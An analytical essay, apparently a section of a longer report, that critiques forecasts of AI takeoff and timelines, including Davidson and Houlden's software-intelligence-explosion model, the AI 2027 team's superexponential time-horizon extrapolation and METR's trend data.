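The simulation varies the human-only times but keeps every speed-up fixed, which Kokotajlo and Lifland list as a limitation. The method that gave a speed-up of 26 from a superhuman researcher has a 90% range of 8 to 139. If the later speed-ups change in proportion, the formula gives a takeoff of about two years with a speed-up of 8 and about four months with a speed-up of 139, compared with ten months at the median values. Kokotajlo and Lifland also asked professional forecasters from FutureSearch, who expected slower progress. Four of them gave a median of 0.55 years for the first gap, and three gave one year for the second.

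This calculation informed the dates in the AI 2027 story but did not determine them. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland said that the timelines and takeoff forecasts mainly explained the team's reasoning. The takeoff forecast helped the team space out the milestones, but rewriting the story for a later date or a slower takeoff would have been a lot of work, so they changed little. The story reaches superintelligence in December 2027, whereas the forecast has a median of April 2028 and an 80% range from June 2027 to beyond 2100.

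### The dispute over false precision

One commenter on Davidson and Houlden's paper objected that the model was far more detailed than anyone's knowledge of its inputs. Davidson replied that the simulation has only four lines and that the paper is long because it approaches each input from several angles. The commenter answered that a 40-page paper with a growth law and a Monte Carlo simulation looks well supported, even though many of its estimates come from asking a few people to guess. One range allowed for efficiency gains of 3 to 300 times from better data, and the commenter saw no reason not to extend it to 3,000 or three million. The commenter argued that most readers will never check these estimates and will overestimate how much evidence there is.

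Davidson accepted part of the criticism and agreed that his range for the ceiling was too narrow. He removed the word "exactly" from the description of what the paper forecasts and added a warning near the top that guesswork significantly influences the results. An earlier draft had more warnings, but reviewers found them excessive. He still defended using explicit numbers, because readers can see where each one comes from, replace it and rerun the model.

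The discussion under the paper partly supports him. One reader added up the listed gains in learning efficiency and got an upper limit of 14 orders of magnitude, not the paper's 12. Davidson corrected the sum but kept the lower limit of 10 used in the simulation. He also worked out that his medians imply that ten times as much effective compute makes research four times as fast. A separate calculation from survey answers gave only 1.5, which rose to 2.2 after another reader noticed a wrong input. Davidson concluded that he might have given too much weight to capability. Readers couldn't have found these problems if the paper had given only a 60% chance of acceleration. But they were comparing guesses with other guesses, and the median r stayed at 1.2. Publishing the numbers lets readers find arithmetic mistakes and contradictory assumptions, but it doesn't help them determine whether the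 capability factor should be 1.7 or 2.5.

The commenter offered no evidence about how readers interpret such papers, but the history of the 21 shows how a guess can come to look like a finding. Six people said 60%, and Kokotajlo and Lifland changed it to 40% and credited the new figure to a survey in their table. Davidson and Houlden then listed the resulting 21 under surveys of researchers, mentioning only "a few other assumptions". Each document explains its own step, but a reader who looks only at the last table sees a survey result.

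Another commenter suggested that with inputs this rough, an informal guess would be better than a calculation. That would be a good argument against a complicated model whose inputs interact in ways nobody can follow, but it is weaker against four lines of arithmetic, because someone guessing the answer still has to weigh the same unknowns.

In a separate discussion of AI 2027's arrival forecast, Lifland defended publishing intuitive estimates. He argued that forecasting advanced AI is important and that no forecast can cover all the main factors without estimating some of them intuitively. He thought publishing the estimates was better than giving only a conclusion, because it lets other people see the reasoning. Kokotajlo and Lifland likewise wrote, in a disclaimer they added to the takeoff supplement in December 2025, that there isn't enough evidence to do without intuitive judgement.

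Peter, his opponent in that discussion, didn't object to publishing such models, but wanted modellers to put the assumptions that largely determine the result first and show how changing them affects it. Lifland agreed that this would be better but said it would have taken much longer and probably led to similar conclusions. That is hard to accept without varying the assumptions, which is how a modeller would find out whether the conclusions stay similar.

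The claim that intuition is unavoidable also depends on which inputs the modeller chooses. The evaluation group METR found that changing one parameter in the later AI Futures Model could move its forecast for fully automated coding from 2028 to 2049. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) argues that this parameter is too poorly defined to pin down, and argues for inputs that researchers can measure more directly, such as how much AI speeds up people's work. But METR's model forecasts arrival, not takeoff. Nobody can yet measure how much a superhuman AI researcher would speed up research, so Lifland's argument is stronger for takeoff than for the arrival forecast he was defending.

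A third participant, Anthony, accepted that forecasters need intuition but questioned how precisely they report it. Forecasters of advanced AI rarely find out whether their intuitions were right, so he saw little reason to trust those intuitions to identify a single median. If a modeller can't say why a median should be 40 rather than 50, Anthony would report the range from 40 to 50. Another participant objected that such a forecaster is refusing to give a probability at all.

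We can apply Anthony's rule to r by keeping Davidson and Houlden's factor of three on either side of the median and letting the median vary with the disputed steps. The two measured values for the capability conversion give medians of 1.0 and 1.5, which put the chance of acceleration (r above 1) at 51% and 68%. Cutting r by half for fixed computing power, as equal weights would suggest, gives a median of 0.8 and a 40% chance. Cutting it by two thirds gives 21%. A modeller who can't choose between these treatments would have to report a chance of acceleration between about 20% and 70%, instead of 60%.

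## Checking where progress is assumed to stop

A forecaster who knew r exactly would still have to decide where progress stops. Under Jones's law, if r is above 1 and there is no limit, software reaches infinity in a finite time, which is 11 months at Davidson and Houlden's median values. A limit must exist, since no program could match a top human expert on the computing power of a pocket calculator. A modeller therefore has to choose how far away the limit is and how progress slows on the way to it. At the median values, the way progress slows has a larger effect than the distance, though forecasters argue mostly about the distance.

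### How the ceiling slows progress

In Davidson and Houlden's model, r falls in equal steps to zero at the ceiling. If the ceiling is N doublings away and r starts at r₀, then after n doublings:

r = r₀ × (1 − n/N)

Progress accelerates for as long as r stays above 1. Setting r to 1 gives the share of the distance over which this lasts:

n/N = 1 − 1/r₀

The share is 17% at a starting r of 1.2 and 58% at 2.4. A higher r therefore speeds up progress in two ways, because each doubling shortens the next by more and the shortening continues for longer.

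The median ceiling is 11 orders of magnitude away. Davidson and Houlden count each order of magnitude as one year of recent AI progress. In their simulation, a year of progress equals eight doublings of software, so the ceiling is 88 doublings away. The table applies their four lines of arithmetic to that ceiling, with p at its median of 0.3. These figures and those for the other runs below are calculated from the published equations.

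| Starting r | Share of the distance with acceleration | Orders of magnitude with acceleration | Top speed compared with the first day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 5% | 0.5 | 1.03 times |
| 1.2 | 17% | 1.8 | 1.3 times |
| 1.7 | 41% | 4.5 | 6.5 times |
| 2.4 | 58% | 6.4 | about 58 times |
| 3.6 | 72% | 7.9 | about 880 times |

The model's results in the last two rows are unrealistic. At r = 2.4, software would at one point double every five hours, which any minimum time for a research cycle would prevent.

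In the median row, progress accelerates for 15 doublings, or a little under five months, and its top speed is only a third higher than its speed on the first day. By the ninth month it is slower than when it started. The first year contains about 35 doublings, which is 4.4 years of progress at recent rates. If software kept up the eightfold speed of the first day, with no feedback, the year would contain 32. At the median values, nearly all of the first year's progress therefore comes from the initial speed-up, and the feedback loop adds three doublings.

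Moving the ceiling changes this result less than one might expect. With r still at 1.2, a ceiling 6 orders of magnitude away gives 27 doublings in the first year, and a ceiling 16 orders away gives 41. Both exceed the 24 doublings needed for three years of progress in one year.

The assumption that r declines in a straight line matters more. Davidson and Houlden say it could be badly wrong in either direction. Returns might worsen long before the ceiling, perhaps because further improvements require huge experiments that nobody has the computing power to run. Or r might stay near its starting value until software is within one order of magnitude of the limit. Then, with the ceiling still 11 orders of magnitude away and r still at 1.2, software completes 80 doublings in just over 10 months. The median run would produce ten years of progress in one year, which Davidson and Houlden give only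 about a 20% chance. No evidence supports the straight line over this alternative.

### Where the 6 to 16 orders come from

Davidson and Houlden estimate the distance in two parts, first up to the efficiency of human learning and then beyond it. They take a human lifetime of learning to require about 10^24 arithmetic operations, and assume that a company will train the first fully automated researcher with about 10^28. If that system also matches a human expert per unit of computing power when running, its training is 10,000 times less efficient than a human's. Training efficiency could then improve by four orders of magnitude before matching a human's, an estimate they widen to between two and six.

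This part of the estimate depends on how inefficient the first such system is. A company that builds it by brute force rather than with clever algorithms has more left to improve. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) assumes a training run ten times as large and so finds five orders of magnitude of room for improvement instead of four.

The second part covers everything beyond human learning:

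| Possible improvement | Guessed gain in efficiency |
|---|---|
| Training on far more data than a brain receives | 10 to 100,000 times |
| Skipping irrelevant material | 3 to 10 times |
| Using better teaching material | 3 to 300 times |
| Escaping the brain's physical constraints | 3 to 100 times |
| Combining the best of human variation | 3 to 10 times |
| Finding fundamentally better learning algorithms | 3 to 30 times |
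| Coordinating better than people can through language | 3 to 10 times |

Only the first row is based on a calculation. Language models learn most efficiently with about 20 pieces of training data per parameter, under the Chinchilla scaling rule. A brain has perhaps 10^14 connections but takes in only about 10^9 pieces of data in 30 years, at one a second. If the same rule applied to brains, training with the right balance of data and connections would match a brain's performance with 4.5 orders of magnitude less computing power. Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that brains may follow a quite different rule, which is why the row starts at a factor of 10.

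For the rest, Davidson said in the discussion under the paper that he asked various people how AI could improve on the brain and how large they guessed each gain to be, then had others review the answers. He added the row on fundamentally better algorithms after a reviewer pointed out that the list might be incomplete. He called this row a catch-all and especially ungrounded. He also thought a week of research and interviews could substantially improve the whole estimate.

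The low guesses add up to 4 orders of magnitude and the high guesses to 14. Davidson and Houlden thought the high total was extreme and that some rows might count the same gain twice, so they cut it to 10. Double counting would inflate the low total too, but they left that at 4. Cutting only the high total moves the middle of the range from 9 to 7.

Adding up all the low guesses and then all the high ones also assumes that every guess errs in the same direction. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, as they did for r, and the range narrows to about 6.5 to 11.5 orders. Two thirds of the remaining variance comes from the row on training data, so further work on the ceiling should probably focus mostly on whether Chinchilla scaling applies to brains.

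There is little historical data for checking the total. Davidson and Houlden note that the largest well-documented gain in training efficiency is about two orders of magnitude over three years, for models at the level of GPT-2. But that gain is a reduction in the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance. The ceiling concerns how much better a model can get with a fixed amount of training compute. Gains of that kind can probably go further, because the computing power needed for a modest ability can't fall very far before it reaches almost nothing. When a reader raised this, Davidson agreed that it weakened the case against a high ceiling and said he knew of no data on gains with fixed training compute. He suggested that researchers could get some by training the best model they can today with the computing power that went into GPT-2 or GPT-3, and then estimating how much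 computing power the software of that time would have needed to match it.

The same reader doubted that 14 orders of magnitude was extreme, since the cost of transistors fell by about eight between 1969 and 2005. Davidson answered that transistors started out far worse than anything evolution had produced, whereas this part of the estimate starts from the brain.

He then reran the simulation, raising the upper limit for gains beyond human learning from 10 to 16. The new limit is the full total of 14, plus two in case some of the ranges were too narrow. He found 16 reasonable, though it seemed too high to him.

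- The chance of more than 3 years of progress within one year barely changed.
- The chance of more than 10 years within one year rose by about 10 percentage points, from about 15%.
- The chance of more than 15 years within four months rose from about zero to about 10%.

The first two results differ because three years of progress needs three orders of magnitude, while ten years needs ten. Davidson and Houlden spread the ceiling evenly between 6 and 16 orders of magnitude away, so every run has room for three years of progress, but in 40% of runs software cannot deliver ten years of progress at any speed. Raising the top of the range to 22 reduces that share to 25%. The dispute over the ceiling's distance therefore matters little to a forecaster who only cares about three years of progress in one year, but it does matter to someone worried about ten.

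### The ceiling also sets the starting value of r

Davidson changed the ceiling in the simulation without changing the starting value of r. But the earlier cut in r from 1.7 to 1.2 already assumed a ceiling 10 orders of magnitude away, with three of those orders covered before full automation. If the ceiling is further away, r falls by less over those three orders, so its starting value should be higher.

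A consistent calculation uses one ceiling for both purposes. Start r at 1.7, let it fall in a straight line to zero, allow three orders of progress before automation, and see how much acceleration is left:

| Distance to the ceiling, three orders before automation | r at full automation | Acceleration after automation |
|---|---|---|
| 7 orders | 0.97 | none |
| 10 orders | 1.19 | 1.1 orders |
| 14 orders | 1.34 | 2.8 orders |
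| 20 orders | 1.45 | 5.2 orders |

Doubling the distance to the ceiling from 10 to 20 orders of magnitude makes the accelerating stretch almost five times as long. If the ceiling is less than about 7.3 orders of magnitude away, acceleration ends before full automation arrives. The ceiling can therefore determine both whether a software intelligence explosion happens and how large it gets.

Davidson and Houlden's main simulation isn't consistent in this sense. A ceiling 10 orders of magnitude away before those three orders of progress would be 7 away at full automation, but the simulation's median is 11. The simulation also draws r and the ceiling independently, so a run can pair a very distant ceiling with an r that only a near one would justify. Linking the two would make progress faster in runs with a distant ceiling and slower in runs with a near one, so very fast and very slow outcomes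 would both become more likely.

### Why early data can't locate a ceiling

Could forecasters measure the ceiling instead of guessing it? The usual approach is to fit a logistic curve, also called a sigmoid, which starts out like an exponential and then levels off. If K is the ceiling and g is the growth rate without one, then:

growth rate = g × (1 − S/K)

When S is at 1% of the ceiling, growth is only 1% slower than it would be with no ceiling, and at 10% of the ceiling it is 10% slower. The curve bends visibly only near its inflection point, at half the ceiling, where the absolute gains stop getting larger. If the ceiling were 11 orders of magnitude away, logistic growth on the first day would be slower by one part in 100 billion.

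Real measurements are far too imprecise to show where progress will stop. METR tracks AI's time horizon, the length of task an AI completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. Task length is measured by how long a skilled human needs. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR's fit gives a doubling time of 129 days since 2023, with a 95% confidence interval of 104 to 158 days. Growth could therefore be almost a fifth slower than the central estimate without anyone being able to tell. On a logistic curve, growth slows that much only when the time horizon has reached almost a fifth of its final value.

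METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* does not fit a logistic curve to the data, partly because with only the left side of the curve to go on, small differences in the data can produce "wildly different asymptotes", or ceilings. METR also says it has seen no sign of the growth slowing.

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted an S-shaped curve to METR's results for 15 leading models released up to November 2025. METR had earlier reported an inflection point far in the future, but Ge and colleagues put it at 6 June 2025. They had more recent data, and they also measured the fit's errors differently. METR uses a logarithmic scale, so a prediction of half the actual time horizon counts as the same error whether that horizon is short or long. Ge and colleagues measured errors in units of time, so a few recent models with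 long horizons largely determined the curve.

A logistic curve reaches half its final height at its inflection point. OpenAI released GPT-5 two months after the fitted curve's inflection point, with a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, so the fitted ceiling can't be much above four and a half hours. About two weeks after the preprint's date, METR added Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to its list. According to Metavert, its time horizon is about 12 hours, on a newer and larger set of tasks. That rules out the fitted ceiling but not a higher one, which a new fit would give.

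Ge and colleagues had said that data alone cannot rule out either view, and their second model is harder to dismiss. It treats a system's ability as the product of two S-curves, one for the underlying language model and one for reasoning, the step-by-step working that developers began training into models in 2024. The first curve has its inflection point in November 2024 and the second in June 2026. A product of S-curves that start at different times can look exponential until the last of them levels off. The ceiling estimated from the data is for techniques that researchers have already found. A takeoff forecast needs the ceiling for techniques that nobody has found yet, which a curve fitted to past results cannot provide.

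A test can also have its own ceiling. METR warns that its measurements of time horizons above 16 hours are unreliable, and *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) explains that the test suite has few tasks left that the newest models can't do. If measured time horizons level off in that range, the cause may be a shortage of hard tasks.

Davidson and Houlden's kind of ceiling would be hard to detect, even though r starts falling at once. At the measured pace of progress, r falls by only about 0.17 every two years. That decline is too small to pick out from the spread in estimates of the returns, which *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) reports as 0.8 to 3.5 across several fields of AI.

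### The dispute over the RE-Bench maximum

Since the data don't determine the ceiling, forecasters sometimes choose it themselves and fit the rest of the curve. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), the AI 2027 team's forecast of when AI would match the best human programmers, did this with scores on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks built by METR. A reference solution scores 1 on RE-Bench, and the best AI score was then about 0.6. To estimate when AI would reach 1.5, roughly the level of the best human, the forecast fitted a logistic curve with an assumed maximum of 2.0, which gave a date of 2026.

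In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, the blogger titotal refitted the curve without fixing its maximum. The best fit levelled off almost immediately, near the scores that AI had already reached. titotal didn't believe this result either, and argued that nobody can estimate a logistic curve's maximum from the data until growth has clearly passed the inflection point, so the original maximum of 2.0 was a guess.

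Lifland and Jurkovic wrote that changing the maximum made little difference, since a shift of 0.25 moved the date by only about half a year. titotal objected that they had tried only values between 1.75 and 2.25, all above their target of 1.5. With a maximum of 1.4, AI would never reach that target. In December 2025 the team added "within this range" to its statement.

In his reply, Lifland agreed that the maximum was an estimate but thought a fit with an estimated maximum was better than no fit. Reference solutions already score 1.0, and there were reasons to think much higher scores were possible, so he saw no sense in giving weight to a curve that stops at about 0.5.

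Lifland is right about the free fit, because the ceiling can't be lower than a score someone has already achieved. But this argument supports a ceiling of at least 1.0, and the forecast can only reach its target if the ceiling is above 1.5. The team based its ceiling of 2.0 on a list of estimated ceilings for the individual tasks, but these average 1.67. The difference matters because the target is so close to the ceiling. If the steepness of the curve stays the same, getting from 0.6 to 1.5 takes about 40% longer with a ceiling of 1.67 than with 2.0, and twice as long with 1.55. Lifland and Jurkovic used a normal distribution around 2.0 with a standard deviation of 0.25, which leaves about a 2% chance that the ceiling is below 1.5. The same distribution centred on 1.67 would leave about 25%. A sensitivity test of a ceiling should include values both above and below the forecast's target.

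This had limited effect on the forecast because the simulation never used the fitted date. titotal found in the code that the forecasters had supplied their own ranges for when AI would score 1.5 on RE-Bench. Lifland's 80% range ran from September 2025 to January 2031, and Jurkovic's from August 2025 to November 2026. Lifland said the fit had informed these ranges, and he agreed that the forecast might be better without the RE-Bench step.

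### What physics rules out

Physical laws seem to offer a firmer ceiling than guesses about brains. The best known is Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information, which allows at most about 3 × 10^20 erasures per joule. Forethought's note on physical limits uses this to calculate the maximum number of 8-bit operations per joule. An operation on two 8-bit numbers produces one 8-bit result, so it erases at least eight bits, or about ten with the intermediate steps. The maximum is therefore about 3 × 10^19 operations per joule. Today's chips perform about 10^13, so there are about 6.5 orders of magnitude left to gain, but only about two are within reach of current chip technology. Reversible computing, which avoids erasing information, could in principle exceed the limit.

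But none of this applies to a software intelligence explosion, which by definition happens on a fixed stock of chips. Landauer's limit restricts how much arithmetic can be done per joule, but it doesn't restrict how much intelligence a given amount of arithmetic can produce. A fixed stock of chips can run only a finite number of different programs, so one of them must be the best. This proves that software has a ceiling, but we can't work out from first principles where it is.

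The same note puts the limit for software at about 12 orders of magnitude. That figure combines five orders of magnitude up to human learning with Davidson and Houlden's own estimate of 4 to 10 beyond it, so it isn't independent of their median of 11. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* repeats the figure, as 12 in its main text and 13 in its summary.

Physical limits are more informative about the slower feedback loops, in which AI also designs better chips and builds more of them. Forethought estimates that AI chips use 0.1% to 0.3% of the world's electricity. Raising that share a hundredfold and capturing about 3,000 times as much energy from sunlight on Earth would allow about five more orders of magnitude of computing power. Solar power collected in space could add another nine. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill point out that a more distant limit gives progress more time to accelerate,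 which raises its top speed as well as its final level. They also expect better chips to allow new software improvements, so software that has reached its ceiling on today's chips could start improving again on the next generation.

The best-supported part of the software estimate comes from biology. Human brains show that learning with about 10^24 operations is possible, much as the reference solutions show that a score of 1.0 on RE-Bench is possible. Whether chips can learn as efficiently is a guess, but a smaller one than any of the seven gains beyond the brain. If human efficiency is the ceiling and is four orders of magnitude away, in the middle of the range of 2 to 6, software would double 22 times in the first year with the other inputs at their medians. That is 2.8 years of progress, only slightly less than the three years that Davidson and Houlden consider likely.

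## Checking the shape of an extrapolated trend

A takeoff model needs a start date. Forecasters often estimate one by extending the trend in METR's time horizon, the length of task that AI can complete, until it reaches a level at which AI could do all of a company's coding. They have to guess both that level and whether the trend will stay straight until then. The level is so far beyond the data that a slight bend in the trend can move the date by years.

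### The measure and its trend

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (METR, 2025) introduced the time horizon. METR timed skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks and had AI models attempt the same tasks. For each model, it fitted a curve relating the chance of success to the time people needed. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. It measures how hard the tasks are, not how long the AI works on them. An AI usually finishes a two-hour task several times faster than a person. Forecasts of full automation tend to use the 80% horizon, which is several times shorter.

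METR first estimated that the horizon doubles about every seven months. In January 2026 it enlarged the test from 170 tasks to 228 and estimated the doubling time again. METR (2026) reports both sets of figures in *Time Horizon 1.1*:

| Period | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

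The horizon has grown faster in recent years than over the whole period, but some of the apparent speed comes from the choice of tasks. On the new set of tasks, the horizons of two early versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%, which made the line between them steeper. The confidence interval for the 131-day doubling time runs from 107 to 161 days.

The newest measurements are the least certain. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's 12-hour time horizon estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 has an interval of 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the test. METR had also measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with its warning about horizons above 16 hours. That model's horizon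 at 80% reliability is about four hours.

Time horizons measured on other sets of tasks grow at similar rates but differ greatly in length. *WeirdML Time Horizons*, based on a separate machine-learning test, finds a doubling time of 4.8 months, close to METR's, but a horizon of 38 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. According to Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, the 50% horizon is about 20 times longer than METR's on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check, and two or three times shorter than METR's on typical work inside AI companies.

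In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam finds a much larger gap for work inside companies. Using data that OpenAI and Google published in late 2026, Naam estimates an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools, and nine minutes at Google. Sixteen minutes is a fifteenth of the four hours that METR measured months earlier. If the horizon on real work doubled every 131 days, it would take about 17 months to grow from 16 minutes to four hours. The total delay would be longer, because the benchmark reached four hours months before the company data was published. Naam also argues that OpenAI's horizon grew much more slowly than the benchmark trend between June and October, in which case the delay would keep growing.

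### What a slight bend does

Suppose the horizon starts at 4 hours and the first doubling takes 131 days. If each doubling then takes a fraction s less time than the one before, n doublings take:

total time = first doubling time × (1 − (1 − s)^n) / s

As n grows, the total time approaches the first doubling time divided by s. The same kind of series made software growth reach infinity when r was above 1. With s at 10%, the horizon becomes infinite after ten times the first doubling time, or about 3.6 years, whatever its starting value.

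The table is an illustration, not a forecast. It uses a 2,000-hour work-year and compares two targets. The higher target, 125 work-years, is a median requirement for full coding automation in the AI Futures Model.

| Each doubling takes | Time to 1 work-year (9.0 doublings) | Time to 125 work-years (15.9 doublings) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% less time than the last | 2.2 years | 2.9 years |
| the same time | 3.2 years | 5.7 years |
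| 10% more time than the last | 4.8 years | 12.8 years |

The assumed shape of the trend also changes how much the other guesses matter. Raising the target 125-fold adds about nine months to the forecast if successive doublings get shorter, two and a half years if they stay the same length, and eight years if they get longer. Halving the starting horizon adds 25 days, 131 days and about 20 months in the same three cases.

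It takes time to tell from the data which row is right. The time horizon on the curve with shortening doubling times is only 24% longer than on the exponential after one year, four and a half times as long after two years, and more than 400 times as long after three. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 alone spans a factor of 13, which is larger than the difference between the curves after two years.

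### How AI 2027 chose its curve

Lifland and Jurkovic's timelines forecast for AI 2027 came in two versions. The simpler one extended the 80% horizon, the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, from 15 minutes in early 2025, with the first doubling taking 4.5 months. It ended at the horizon each forecaster thought a superhuman coder would need, which was 1.5 months for Jurkovic and 10 years for Lifland. The version they preferred started later, when AI reached an assumed score on RE-Bench, and stopped extending the horizon at roughly 100 working hours. It then added direct guesses for how long the remaining steps would take, which totalled about two years, not counting any speed-up from AI.

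Both versions gave a probability of around 40% to an exponential and about as much to a "superexponential" curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. In June 2025 titotal, who works as a computational physicist, objected that infinitely many curves grow faster than an exponential. The forecasters had published no equation for theirs and had not explained the 10%. They offered four arguments for a curve of this general kind:

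- **Companies had begun releasing models sooner after training them.** titotal showed that this counts against the curve. If older models waited longer for release, their true dates are earlier, and moving those points back makes the trend less steep. Lifland and Kokotajlo agreed and withdrew the argument.
- **The horizon had recently doubled faster, every 3.5 months in 2024 and 2025.** titotal answered that progress might have moved to a faster exponential, or received a one-time boost from training models to act as agents. By December 2025 Kokotajlo leaned towards a similar explanation. In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* he notes that other benchmarks sped up as well, including ones that nobody expects to be superexponential, and that companies can't keep expanding reinforcement learning as quickly as they have since 2024.
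- **Long tasks may get relatively easier.** A week-long task can be far more complex than an hour-long one, but the forecasters thought a year-long task might require few skills that a week-long one doesn't. They guessed that going from a week to a year might be twice as easy as going from an hour to a week. Each step is about six doublings, and 0.9^6 is roughly a half, so the guess matches the 10%.
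- **An AI that outperforms people at every length might have an infinite horizon.** The forecasters didn't fully endorse this argument in 2025. METR measures whether an AI succeeds, not whether it beats a person. An AI could therefore outperform people on tasks of every length and still have a finite horizon, as long as its own success rate falls on longer tasks.

Most of the case depends on the third argument. titotal doubted it for language models, which learn from examples, because short tasks have many more published examples and tutorials than year-long projects. Lifland replied that the argument is strongest at long horizons. He thought going from 100 to 1,000 years was much easier than going from 1 to 10 days, but he was less sure about going from 1 to 10 weeks.

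In the discussion that followed, titotal tested the curve at those lengths. With the median inputs, the length of task AI can complete would grow from 1,000 work-years to 10,000 in about five weeks, before counting any speedup from automated research, which the model adds separately. Chips, data and staff hardly change in five weeks. A person doing a task that long would spend years learning, and the equivalent for an AI would be training a new model. titotal suspected that the forecasters were counting the effect of automated research twice.

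This objection shows that the argument is missing a step. Even if a year-long task needs few new skills, the curve holds only if developers train AI in those skills sooner. The forecasters had no measurement of how much research each doubling takes.

### An infinity that ignores the starting point

If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months. titotal pointed out that this would happen even if AI started with a horizon of a nanosecond and a superhuman coder needed one of a trillion years. A Reddit user had already changed the starting horizon in the published code from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. The most likely arrival date was still mid-2026, but the median moved to 2035, presumably because the exponential runs had 36 more doublings to complete.

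The AI 2027 team conceded that shortening every doubling by 10% was a crude method. They said the model would ideally give the curve some chance of starting to bend after each doubling. They still thought it reasonable to give substantial probability to a time horizon that becomes infinite on an extended version of METR's test. titotal accepted that such a curve could be a useful approximation over a short period, since the model stops using it at the target, but wanted evidence for the curve.

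The superexponential forecast is also insensitive to realistic differences in inputs. Lifland's target was 80 times as long as Jurkovic's. That difference delays the superhuman coder by 28 months on the exponential curve with the median inputs, but by less than eight months on the superexponential curve. These figures are calculated from the published inputs and leave out the speed-up from AI. Two forecasters who both use the superexponential curve can therefore disagree widely about what a superhuman coder requires and still arrive at similar dates.

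Lifland and Jurkovic drew most inputs at random from ranges, but they fixed the shortening at 10% and the starting horizon at 15 minutes. titotal considered the lack of a range for the shortening especially serious because few inputs affect the result as much. The team had briefly tested a range and thought it made little difference. They were partly right for Jurkovic's target, where raising the shortening from 5% to 20% cuts the time needed from 36 months to 20. For Lifland's target, the same change cuts the time from 51 months to 22.

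Lifland had already added a range in an updated model, which appeared on the website shortly before titotal published the critique. The update also delayed the bend in many runs. It assigned a 25% probability to doublings getting shorter at once, 10% to doublings getting longer, and most of the rest to a bend that begins at a longer horizon. titotal couldn't see why a curve would behave this way. Lifland again argued that long tasks get relatively easier, though he wasn't sure a delayed bend was the right way to model this.

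### Running the model backwards

Besides the bend in its curve, the AI 2027 model included a speed-up from AI's help with research, which grew exponentially as AI approached the superhuman coder milestone. Even the "exponential" curve was therefore superexponential in calendar time, and Lifland and Kokotajlo agreed to make this clear. Without the speed-up, Lifland's median in the preferred version of the model was four years later.

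titotal ran this part of the model backwards from 2025. It implied that AI progress in 2025 was 66% faster than in 2022, although Jurkovic had estimated that AI tools made algorithmic progress only 3% to 30% faster. The forecasters had set the present speed-up to 1.1, but the equation let it fall below 1 in earlier years, as if researchers without AI worked more slowly than researchers without AI actually did. To get 1.0 in 2022 and 1.1 in 2025, they would have had to lower the speed-up from a superhuman coder to just 1.17. One commenter suggested splitting progress into a human part and an AI part and letting only the AI part grow exponentially.

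Lifland and Kokotajlo replied that they hadn't had time to study this objection closely, and that the effect of automation seemed reasonable to them. Six months later, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* moved the median date for the superhuman coder about five years later, from January 2027 to December 2031 at Lifland's settings. The largest share, about two years, came from lowering the estimated effect of AI's help before that point. The old model had assumed that software improvements don't get harder to find over time, which the team hadn't noticed, and a bug had made the intermediate speed-ups too large. Slower growth in staff and chips, computing power for experiments, and revised estimates of the trend each added about a year. In their first reply, Lifland and Kokotajlo had doubted that the critique would move their median much, though Lifland later edited the reply to say it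 might.

The critique also covered a graph that the team had published and shared as a picture of its forecast, though no version of the model had produced the curve. The caption gave a shortening of 15%, not 10%. The first version showed a horizon of 30 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet instead of 15, and left out GPT-2 and GPT-3, whose results made the fit look worse. Lifland plotted real simulations that reached a superhuman coder in March 2027 and agreed that the graph didn't represent them. The team apologised and paid titotal $500 for finding the mistakes.

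A better fit to past data wouldn't have settled the shape of the trend. titotal fitted two three-parameter curves to METR's results, and both matched almost equally well. One was the AI 2027 type, with a shortening of 8.4%, which reaches infinity by 2030. The other, whose exponent is quadratic in time, gives a horizon of a few months in 2030. Lifland and Kokotajlo agreed that their choice of function was fairly arbitrary and that the model should ideally allow for several. They found titotal's alternative less plausible than their own, but this was also an intuition. With 11 data points, titotal saw no basis for fitting anything more complicated than METR's exponential.

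### The same parameter in the AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Model replaced the superhuman coder with the Automated Coder, an AI that could take over all of a company's coding. The model still estimates when this AI will arrive by extending METR's trend to a guessed horizon, but the trend now depends on effective compute instead of the calendar. If growth in chips or research staff slows, the trend slows too, and if AI speeds up research, the trend speeds up. A parameter called the doubling difficulty growth factor controls any further bend. If it is 1, every doubling of the horizon needs the same number of orders of magnitude of effective compute, and if it is 0.9, each doubling needs 10% fewer orders of magnitude than the one before.

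The team still prefers a factor below 1, now mainly because it expects AI eventually to outperform people at every task length, an argument the AI 2027 forecasters had hesitated to endorse. Users who disagree can choose an exponential in the model.

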